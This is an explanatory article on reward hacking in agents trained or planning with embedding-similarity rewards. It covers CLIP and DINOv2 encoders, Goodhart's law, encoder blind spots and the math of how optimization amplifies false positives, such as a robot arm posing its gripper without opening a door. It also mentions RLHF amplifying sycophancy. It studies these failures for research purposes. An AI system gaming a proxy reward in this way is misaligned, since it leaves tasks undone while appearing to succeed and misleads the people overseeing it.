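# When agents maximize embedding similarity and reach states that only look like the goal

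## Scoring a state by how close its embedding lies to the goal

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, rewarding it for how closely its camera image matched the written instruction. The arm moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle.

Scoring a state by embedding similarity lets people give an agent a goal without writing a program that checks whether the agent has reached it. Someone gives the goal as a sentence or a picture. A neural network turns the goal and the agent's current camera image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the agent earns more reward the closer the two lists are. This is useful because it is hard to express in code whether an agent has built a house, even in a simulator that tracks every object, and collecting human judgments on thousands of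 attempts is expensive. However, an agent can reach a state that scores well while the task is not done, which is called a false positive. To detect false positives, researchers need a separate measure of true success, which they take from the simulator's internal state or from people who watch the result.

### How encoders learn

An encoder is a network that turns an image, a video or a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Some encoders produce one vector for a whole image, while others produce one for each patch in a grid. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the second kind for robot planning. Its encoder divides a 196-by-196-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid and produces 384 numbers for each patch. Training, rather than a person, determines what the individual numbers stand for, and two kinds of training matter most here.

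OpenAI's CLIP learns from images with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each image is compared with its own caption and 32,767 captions that belong to other images.

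CLIP is trained to pick the caption that matches an image from a batch of captions. If the image shows a robot arm and a door, recognizing those two things is usually enough. Recognizing whether the gripper touches the handle would help only if another caption in the batch described nearly the same scene without the contact. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting the words of each caption, which requires more detail, but found that matching whole captions was about four times as efficient.

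DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained it on 142 million images using two networks, a student and a teacher (*DINOv2*, 2023). The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Some patches are also masked in the student's input but not the teacher's, and the student learns to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the procedure needs no labels. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate an image's content, and that training on them may lose fine detail. But DINOv2 comes without a matching text encoder, so systems built on it normally use an image as the goal.

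### From closeness to reward

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many planners use a distance instead. If both vectors have length 1, as CLIP's do after its training code normalizes them, the choice does not affect which state ranks above which. Expanding the squared distance gives

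‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the distance falls exactly as the cosine rises. Vectors of unequal length break this equivalence. Suppose the goal is (1, 0). The vector (3, 0) has a perfect cosine of 1 but a squared distance of 4, while (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of only 0.8 and a squared distance of 0.4.

A similarity reward puts one of these measures to work. For a goal sentence ℓ and a camera image o, the reward is

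r(o) = cos(E_text(ℓ), E_image(o))

where E_text and E_image are the two encoders. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this reward to a simulated humanoid, with goal sentences as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For a goal picture g, the image encoder processes both sides, and the reward is either a cosine or a negative distance:

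r(o) = cos(E_image(g), E_image(o))  or  r(o) = −‖E_image(o) − E_image(g)‖

Fu and colleagues rank failed attempts by their distance to a goal image until the arm first succeeds.

The reward can also be binary. In the Google DeepMind paper *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues compare the image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other tasks in the same environment. They convert the similarities into probabilities, and when the goal's probability passes a threshold, they give a reward of 1 and the episode ends. A state that falls just short of the goal can still earn the reward if its image resembles the goal sentence sufficiently more than it resembles the other sentences.

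None of these formulas contains the angle of the door. Whatever the agent learns about the door, it learns through the embedding.

### Two ways to push the score up

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy, the rule (usually another neural network) that turns observations into actions. In Rocamonde and colleagues' setup, the policy acts in a simulator and the program stores the resulting images. At regular intervals, CLIP encodes a batch of these images, and the program computes the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of the goal sentence, which needs to be encoded only once. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy toward actions it estimates will bring more total reward, and the cycle repeats over many episodes. The score therefore shapes behavior from the start, including in attempts that come nowhere near the goal.

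During such training, Baumli and colleagues logged the simulator's measure of true success alongside the CLIP reward, without giving it to the agent. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, would appear on their plots as a CLIP reward that keeps climbing while true success drops. They did not see this within their training budget.

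Each time a planner has to act, it searches for a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal, rather than improving a policy over many episodes. Trying every candidate on a real robot would be slow and sometimes destructive, so the search runs inside a latent world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor. The predictor is a second network that takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding, so the model doesn't have to generate images of future frames. Zhou and colleagues keep the DINOv2 encoder unchanged and train only the predictor, on recorded trajectories, to reduce the squared difference between the embedding it predicts and the embedding of the actual next frame.

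The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal picture.
2. Draw a population of action sequences at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
3. Run each sequence through the predictor and measure how far the final predicted embedding lies from the goal's embedding.
4. Keep the sequences with the smallest distances, called the elites, and refit the Gaussian to them.
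5. Draw again from the new Gaussian, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Execute the beginning of the resulting plan, take a new camera image and start over.

Zhou and colleagues report that planning with ten rounds of 100 sequences takes 53 seconds on one graphics processor. They also tried following the gradient of the distance directly. On Push-T, a task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, this succeeded in 28% of trials, compared with 86% for CEM. Larger CEM searches are common. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines an evaluation in which each plan takes 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 candidates. The planner then executes the average of the last round's elites, a sequence it has never scored.

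The distance measure varies between systems. Zhou and colleagues minimize a squared distance. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), where the encoder learned from video, the planner minimizes the sum of absolute differences, and the robot executes only the first action before planning again. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same method with a predictor trained on data from many kinds of robot. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) uses one minus the cosine similarity as its cost. All these planners rank candidates only by how close they come to the goal's embedding. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) conclude that planning can succeed only if the candidate closest in embedding space also satisfies the task's physical criterion, which the usual training of a world model does not require.

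### What an encoder leaves out

If an encoder preserved every difference between images, comparing embeddings would be little better than comparing pixels, and a change in the light would count as a step away from the goal. To recognize the same door in the morning and in the evening, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to images that differ in brightness. An embedding is called invariant to a change if the change leaves it the same.

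Much of an embedding's invariance comes from deliberate choices in training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the common method in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. The trainer alters each image at random, for example by shifting its colors or rotating it, and teaches the network to map all the altered versions to the same point. Whether this helps depends on the later task. Invariance to rotation helps a network recognize objects in aerial photographs, where no direction is up, but it removes the information needed to tell which way up a photograph should go. Invariance to color is harmless unless the task depends on color, such as telling red cars from yellow ones.

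Xiao and colleagues measured how training with random rotation affects the information an embedding keeps about an image's angle. They trained a network with a standard method, then fitted a simple linear classifier to its embeddings to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated to. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time. When they added random rotation to the training, accuracy fell to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The embedding still carried some information about the angle, but a linear classifier could recover much less of it.

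CLIP's trainers altered images only by cropping them, but captions also make the embeddings less sensitive to some visual differences, since training does little to separate two scenes that people would describe in the same words. DINOv2 is trained without captions, but its student network is trained to match the teacher network's output across different crops of an image. This should make the whole-image embedding less sensitive to an object's position in the frame, though the training on individual patches counteracts this for the patch embeddings.

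An encoder has a blind spot when it discards a difference that the task depends on, so that scenes that differ in an important way get nearly the same embedding. A blind spot can be partial. Hara and Suzuki used linear regression to read the position of a robot's hand from the embeddings in a block-stacking task that allows an error of 2 cm. The median error was 3.10 cm with a small DINOv2 encoder, 2.10 cm with a large one and 4.02 cm with V-JEPA 2. The embeddings encode roughly where the hand is, but not precisely enough to determine whether it is within the 2 cm tolerance. A more elaborate readout might recover more, but the planner uses only the distance between embeddings. The images did contain the hand's position in enough detail. In a world model that Hara and Suzuki trained from scratch, the error fell from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm when they made the hand's position an additional training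 target.

An encoder's blind spots cause occasional mistakes when someone uses it to sort photographs. But an agent that maximizes embedding similarity searches through states, and it may settle on precisely those that the encoder confuses with the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Three causes of failure

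A low success rate can have at least three causes, which need different fixes, so it does not by itself show that the encoder caused the failures.

The encoder can score a real image wrongly. For example, when the camera shows a closed door with the gripper in the right place, the image's embedding may lie about as close to the goal as an open door's would, or closer. More training on the same reward does not fix this and, if anything, makes the agent better at reaching the wrong state.

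Planners can also fail because the world model predicts the future wrongly, even if the encoder is good. The predicted embedding lies near the goal, but when the robot executes the plan, it ends up somewhere else. Search makes this worse because a planner that samples many candidates can favor those whose results the model overestimates, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. An agent rewarded only on images of states it has actually reached does not face this problem.

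Zhang and Li tested whether bad choices come from errors in the predicted embeddings or from the embedding distance itself. They executed every candidate in the planner's last round from the same starting state and scored each outcome twice, first with the embedding the model had predicted and then with the embedding of the image the agent actually reached. Their measure of a bad choice is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. In a maze task, it fell from 0.61 with predicted embeddings to 0.06 with real ones, so most of the error came from the prediction. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even a perfect predictor would hardly help there, because the distance between the embeddings of real images is a poor guide to which of these candidates comes closest to success.

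The remaining cause is that the agent never finds the goal, although the score would have correctly identified it. Fu and colleagues trained one set of agents without any similarity reward, giving the arm 1 when it completed the task and 0 otherwise. That reward is always correct about success, yet the agents had a success rate of zero on four of ten tasks, including pressing a button. With such a reward, an agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. A similarity reward is meant to solve this problem by rewarding partial progress, but an agent trained on one can also fail to find the goal.

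To tell whether the scoring or the agent's search failed, one can compare the score of the state where the agent stopped with that of an image of the task properly done. If the finished task scores clearly higher, the encoder ranked the two correctly and the agent failed to get there. If it does not, the problem is the encoder's scoring. An encoder can also score the goal correctly but the states leading to it badly. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward peaked at roughly the right place but was badly shaped elsewhere, and they could not train a successful agent until they drew the scene with more realistic textures.

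Tampering with the camera or the reward program is a different problem from the failures discussed here. An agent could raise its score by holding a photograph of an open door in front of the lens or by altering the program that computes the reward, and the score would then no longer depend on the scene. In the failures discussed here, the camera works and the program runs as written, and a person looking at the same picture would see that the door is shut.

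## Why maximizing an imperfect similarity score favors its errors

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but a similarity reward also relies on a regularity: pictures scored as similar to the phrase "an open door" usually show an open door. This holds for pictures taken for other reasons, but may fail for pictures that an agent produced by maximizing the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which such a regularity breaks: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

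### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The regressional variant arises whenever a score is the sum of true progress and some error. Picking the candidate with the highest score selects for both. Suppose that progress and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The best-scoring of 10 candidates will on average be 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in both progress and error. For the best of 1,000, the figure is 2.29. As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the winner's progress by more, but the winner's true progress also increases. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore treats this variant as the most benign, since the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected progress.

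An encoder's errors are worse than this kind of noise because they are fixed for each state. If the encoder barely registers the door, a shut door scores nearly as high as an open one every time. The shut-door state is also easier to reach, because the agent need not find the handle, grip it or pull. Suppose that out of 1,000 random action sequences, 50 bring the gripper to the right place without opening the door, one opens it, and all 51 score about the same. A planner that picks the top score will then leave the door shut about 98% of the time.

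How badly selection goes wrong also depends on how large the errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the score as true utility plus error and keep only the outcomes whose score passes a threshold. If extreme errors are very rare and independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the remaining outcomes grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that its extremes are much more common than those of the utility, nearly every outcome above a high threshold passed because of a huge error, and the average utility falls back to what it was without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal or harmful to it.

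Neither result settles what happens with similarity rewards. A cosine cannot exceed 1 and a negative distance cannot exceed 0, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the good case doesn't apply either, because it requires a utility that can grow forever, and a door can only be fully open. It also requires the error to be independent of the utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Independence clearly fails when there is a blind spot, because the error that inflates the score appears precisely when the door is shut.

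In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into states where the regularity never held. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. CLIP, which was trained on captioned internet pictures, can fail in a similar way. A simulated robot in training can twist itself into positions that hardly any of those pictures show, and the similarity between such an image and a goal sentence may mean very little. Checking the score on ordinary images would not reveal the problem, because the extreme states are too rare among them to affect the correlation.

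The causal variant fits the robot arm that Fu and colleagues trained to open a door. In recordings of successful attempts, a certain gripper position occurs with an open door because pulling the handle produces both. An agent can also move the gripper there without pulling the handle, which leaves the door shut. The correlation would survive selecting only high-scoring recordings of successful attempts, but it fails when an agent acts to raise the score.

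The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goal, such as employees who learn which figures their manager checks and adjust them. A planner that only minimizes a distance has no other goal, so this variant is mostly irrelevant here.

### Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity

An encoder can err by ignoring a difference that matters or by responding to one that doesn't. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the first error excessive invariance and the second excessive sensitivity. A blind spot is a case of excessive invariance. Excessive sensitivity harms an agent's behavior when an irrelevant change moves the state's embedding toward the goal's embedding.

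To show how far invariance can go, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Some of those numbers determine the class, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the class numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, yet the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They also searched for such images by following gradients in a standard network, which cannot run backwards, and it failed in the same way.

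High accuracy does not rule out such errors. In a toy task, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network was right 100% of the time, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for keeping enough information to identify the class but not for representing anything more. Similarly, training CLIP to match images with captions does not reward it for representing details that the matching doesn't require.

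Excessive sensitivity is the more familiar error. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) adjusted a mosaic of colored blocks until an image classifier labeled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

How an agent searches affects which of the two errors it is more likely to run into. States in a blind spot tend to be numerous and ordinary. For example, once the gripper is in place, the score hardly changes whether the door is shut or ajar. An agent reaches these states by doing the easy part of the task, so a few hundred random samples or an early stage of reinforcement learning can be enough to find them.

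The cat mosaic, by contrast, depends on many color values being just right. A search that follows the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels can find such a pattern, while random sampling almost never will. A robot also cannot set individual pixels, because it only chooses movements, and physics and the camera determine which images can result. Reinforcement learning on real or simulated camera images should therefore mostly exploit blind spots and broad sensitivities, such as a higher score for an arm pose that the task does not require.

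A planner that searches inside a world model is less constrained, because a predicted embedding need not match any image the camera could take. Gradient-based search, or sampling over many rounds, can find actions whose predicted embedding is close to the goal's only because the predictor is wrong. Tian and colleagues point out that a longer search can keep more of these actions.

Making an encoder less sensitive to small changes can make it miss more of the changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that others had trained to ignore small changes to an image, some with a mathematical guarantee, and found small changes that altered what people saw in the image but not the classifier's answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial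 Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) report that classifiers with this training were more vulnerable to such changes than classifiers without it. A robot may need to detect a change this small, such as a gap of a few pixels between gripper and handle.

### An arm and a door

A made-up encoder shows how both errors can lead an agent away from the task even when the goal has the best possible score. Let a be the distance between the arm and its pose in the goal picture, and o the distance between the door and fully open, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the squared distance between the embeddings is

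D = 0.9a² + 0.1o²

The task is only about the door. The weight of 0.9 on the arm is thus excessive sensitivity, and the weight of 0.1 on the door is a partial blind spot. Lower values of D are better:

| State | a | o | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm away, door shut (start) | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Door fully open, arm withdrawn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Door mostly open, arm off | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.148 |
| Arm in place, door shut | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
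| Goal picture | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

A planner choosing between the shut door at a distance of 0.100 and the mostly open door at 0.148 will choose the shut door. Even a fully open door has a larger distance than the shut one when the arm is off by more than a third, since 0.9a² then exceeds 0.1. A robot that opened the door and then withdrew its arm would have done the task, but its distance would be more than twice that of the shut door.

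When the goal is a picture, no false positive can beat an exact copy of it, because an image has distance zero to itself. A false positive can still tie with that copy or beat other successful states. This guarantee doesn't hold when the goal is a sentence, so the image with the highest similarity to "an open door" might not show an open door.

Even with a picture as the goal, the agent may never reach it. Moving the arm into place lowers D from 1 to 0.1, which is 90% of the possible improvement, without touching the door. To get the remaining 10%, the arm has to leave its pose and reach for the handle. If the handle is at a = 0.5, D rises from 0.1 to 0.325 on the way. A search that accepts only immediate improvements will therefore stop with the door still shut. A planner that looks far enough ahead could still reach the goal if one of its candidate plans happens to open the door and bring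 the arm back.

If the door's weight drops to zero, D = a² and better search no longer helps. With the arm in place, the distance is 0 whether the door is open or shut, so the outcome depends on other things, such as how often each state occurs among the candidates. A small side effect can also decide it. If opening the door leaves the arm off by 0.1, the distance is 0.01 with the door open and 0 with it shut, so the search will favor leaving it shut.

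Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a score that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, put the freed resources into an attribute that counts, and get a higher score. In their example, a recommender system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but not diversity or community well-being, and total utility rises at first and then falls.

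By this reasoning, a robot would leave a shut door shut and might even close an open one if that saved a movement. But this result depends on a trade-off. If the arm can reach the pictured pose only by pulling the door, the door will open even though it has zero weight in the similarity score.

### How training shifts the mix of outcomes

Researchers often start from a policy that already does something sensible and train it on the new reward. To keep it from changing too much, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the initial policy produces outcome x, π(x) for the probability under the new policy, and r(x) for the reward. Training then aims to maximize

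J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, so 1/β measures the optimization pressure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy has a simple form, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Define the distribution

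π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z

Putting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π\*(x))

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is never negative and is 0 only if the two are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the outcomes with the highest reward, as it would with no penalty.

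For any two outcomes x and y, the formula gives

π\*(x) / π\*(y) = (π₀(x) / π₀(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If the encoder's output doesn't depend on whether the door is open or shut, both states get the same reward, so the exponential equals 1. If shut doors were nine times as common as open ones before training, they are still nine times as common afterward, for any β above zero.

Under weak pressure, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. For a class of outcomes with initial share p₀, the share after training is then about

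p ≈ p₀ · [1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all outcomes)/β]

A class of attempts becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds the overall average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition to explain why language models increasingly agree with users' false beliefs, and *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on robots. A false positive can therefore become more common if it scores higher than the average attempt, even if it scores no higher than a success. Early in training, the average attempt is often a clear failure.

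Suppose that 10% of the initial policy's attempts succeed, 15% are false positives and 75% fail in other ways. Successes and false positives earn 0.6 and the other failures 0.2, so the average is 0.3. With 1/β = 5, the multipliers are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 for the first two classes and exp(1) ≈ 2.7 for the other failures:

- successes: 0.10 × 20.1 ≈ 2.01
- false positives: 0.15 × 20.1 ≈ 3.01
- other failures: 0.75 × 2.7 ≈ 2.04

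Dividing by the total of 7.06 gives about 28% successes, 43% false positives and 29% other failures. The shares of successes and false positives have both almost tripled, so someone who monitors only the success rate will see the improvement but miss that false positives are now the most common outcome. As the pressure increases further, successes approach 40% and false positives 60%, so the success rate never exceeds 40%.

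A small difference in reward changes the outcome at higher pressure. Each cell in the table gives the share of successes, followed by the share of false positives. The other failures earn a reward of 0.2 in every case.

| 1/β | Both earn 0.60 | Successes 0.60, false positives 0.65 | Successes 0.65, false positives 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 15% | 10%, 15% | 10%, 15% |
| 5 | 28%, 43% | 25%, 49% | 34%, 39% |
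| 10 | 38%, 57% | 28%, 68% | 50%, 46% |
| 20 | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 64%, 36% |
| 50 | 40%, 60% | 5%, 95% | 89%, 11% |

If false positives earn slightly more than successes, the success rate first rises and then falls below where it began. If successes earn slightly more, false positives still triple at moderate pressure before they decline. Stopping early would help in the first case and hurt in the second. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first pattern, a rise followed by a fall, for ways of selecting among a language model's outputs, where the true reward either moves in only one direction or has a single turning point.

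These calculations give every outcome in a class the same reward. Real rewards vary within a class, and under strong optimization only the highest ones matter. Shapira and colleagues show that optimization can make failures more common even if they score lower on average, because a few of them score very high.

They also calculate the effect of drawing N candidates and keeping the best, which resembles one round of the cross-entropy method (CEM). A candidate that scores higher than a fraction U of all candidates gets the weight N · U^(N−1). With N = 300, the weight is almost zero at the median, about 15 at the 99th percentile, and about 222 at the 99.9th. CEM repeats the selection over many rounds, so its results depend heavily on whether successes or false positives have the highest scores.

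Real training only approximates the formula. A neural network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, and training can produce behavior that the initial policy never showed. If chance affects what happens after an action, the agent cannot freely choose among outcomes. The formula also does not describe agents that start from random behavior and are not penalized for changing it, as in many experiments with CLIP rewards.

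### When an imperfect score does no harm

An imperfect score is safe to maximize if it ranks all policies in the same order as true success does. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if one ranks some policy above another and the other reward ranks those two policies the opposite way. They prove that when policies can vary continuously, as a neural network's action probabilities can, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is the same for every policy. A similarity reward is very unlikely to rank every policy exactly as true success does, and the arm-and-door score does not.

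If the agent can choose only among a finite set of policies, there is always a different reward that is informative and still not hackable, but that does not make a particular encoder's similarity safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a degenerate case in the proof that such a reward exists and extends the theory to world models. It calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true order of two policies. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable for any informative model that does not already rank the policies correctly. Even on finite sets, a safe alternative model is not guaranteed to exist. The paper guarantees only that a planner avoids reversals above a chosen size if it does not plan too far ahead.

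These theorems apply a strict standard, since they concern whether a reversal exists anywhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that we cannot infer from hackability whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Training may never come near the two policies whose ranking is reversed.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric condition for when optimizing a policy for a proxy reward can lower its true reward. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a reward is a direction in that space. Maximizing the reward means moving to the corner farthest in that direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are close, both lead to the same corner. Once the angle between them passes a critical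 value, the policy jumps to a different corner and true reward can fall. The paper also derives a rule for stopping training before that happens.

It also matters which outcomes the errors affect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed training by policy gradient, in which each step slightly raises the probability of outcomes that did better than average. In their simplest case, the speed at which an outcome gains weight is

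probability of the outcome × (its reward − the current average reward)

An outcome scored below the initial average generally does not gain probability, so the size of the error in its score matters little unless the outcome is among the best. Errors that lower a score therefore often do less harm than errors that raise it.

Errors on rare outcomes also have little effect, because training changes the probability of rare outcomes slowly. This protection weakens the longer training lasts. In the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the initial probability below which a wrongly scored outcome is still harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. The formula for the ideal policy shows what could happen in the limit. If a false positive occurs once in a million attempts and earns 0.6, while everything else earns 0.2, then with 1/β = 50 its probability would rise to more than 99%. An actual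 agent might never produce this outcome during training and so never learn to repeat it.

When successes and false positives score the same, policy gradient can also increase the ratio of false positives to successes. If each class in the example above were a single outcome, the success would gain weight at a rate of 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the more common false positive at 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The ideal policy would keep their ratio fixed. Shang and colleagues prove that a common outcome with a mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. An encoder that gives a good score to a gripper hovering near the handle could therefore slow learning even if the open door scores higher, while one that underrates the hovering gripper could speed it up. Their proofs cover simple policies with exact gradients, not robots controlled by neural networks.

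A learned reward can have a low prediction error and still lead to high regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. Luo and colleagues note this result, which comes from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 test images perfectly and gives a 1 to the remaining one, which deserves a 0. Its average error is 0.001. If an agent can reach the scene in that image more easily than the goal, it may end up there on every attempt, with a regret of 1. The average error weights each image by how often it occurs in the test data, but training can make the agent reach that scene more often.

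### How common and how reachable false positives are

None of these results shows how many false positives a given encoder has. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the door example are invented, and no known theory derives the corresponding numbers for CLIP or DINOv2 from how those models were trained. Using the reweighting formula requires the initial share and mean reward of each class of outcomes. To get them, someone has to run the policy, score the attempts and check which ones truly succeeded.

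Whether an agent can reach a false positive depends on the robot as well as the encoder. A robot can place its gripper in front of a shut door in a few movements, so it can easily reach that false positive. Another might require the arm to pass through a table, and its high score does no harm because the robot can't get there. The same encoder could therefore be safe with one robot or starting position and fail with another.

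Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimization backfires, using small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward, and increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward ended below its earlier peak. This figure doesn't apply to encoders. It leaves out cases in which an agent settles on a false positive without first doing better, and an encoder's errors are not random, since they depend on which differences between scenes it learned to ignore.

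## Tests of the encoder alone: different scenes with similar embeddings

Researchers can study an encoder's errors without an agent by choosing the images themselves. Some search existing pictures for pairs that show different things but have similar embeddings, which mainly reveals differences the encoder misses. Others change a picture's pixels to push its similarity score as high as possible, which mainly reveals where the encoder is too sensitive to pixel changes.

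### Finding pictures that CLIP confuses

An automatic search for CLIP's blind spots needs a second measure of how different two pictures are. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2 for this in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They took pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images, and kept the pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. The two pictures in a pair can differ in something as plain as whether a dog faces left or right.

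If one picture of such a pair is the goal, an agent that produces the other gets a similarity reward above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The pairs are less conclusive for goals written as sentences. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 · 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, so their similarities to the same sentence can differ by up to 0.32. That would be a large difference for CLIP, because even a picture and a caption that fits it well have a similarity of only about 0.3, as Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) note in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. Two pictures with similar embeddings can therefore still differ clearly in how well they match "an open door".

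The search also depends on DINOv2, because it keeps only pairs that DINOv2 separates. It therefore cannot find differences that DINOv2 misses, including those that both encoders miss. Hara and Suzuki's measurements of the robot's hand position suggest that DINOv2 does miss some differences.

Tong and colleagues inspected 150 of the pairs by hand and wrote two questions about each to make a benchmark called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). They used it to test multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would earn about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25% on the pairs.

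Many of these models use CLIP to process images, but not all of their wrong answers come from CLIP. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traced individual errors through a model that combines CLIP with a language model. For one MMVP picture, the model answered that a cup was on a surface, although a gloved hand was holding it. This error arose after the encoder, since CLIP's output contained the glove and the model answered correctly once the question mentioned a mitten. In another picture, an elderly person was standing with a walker, and the model answered "sitting". This error arose inside the encoder, since CLIP's output contained concepts related to sitting and wheelchairs, and removing them corrected the answer.

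### Nine kinds of confusion

To test encoders without a language model, Tong and colleagues built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM. GPT-4 sorted the MMVP questions into nine general patterns, such as orientation, counting and color. For each pattern, the team assembled 15 pairs of images with a short description of each image. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images to their descriptions.

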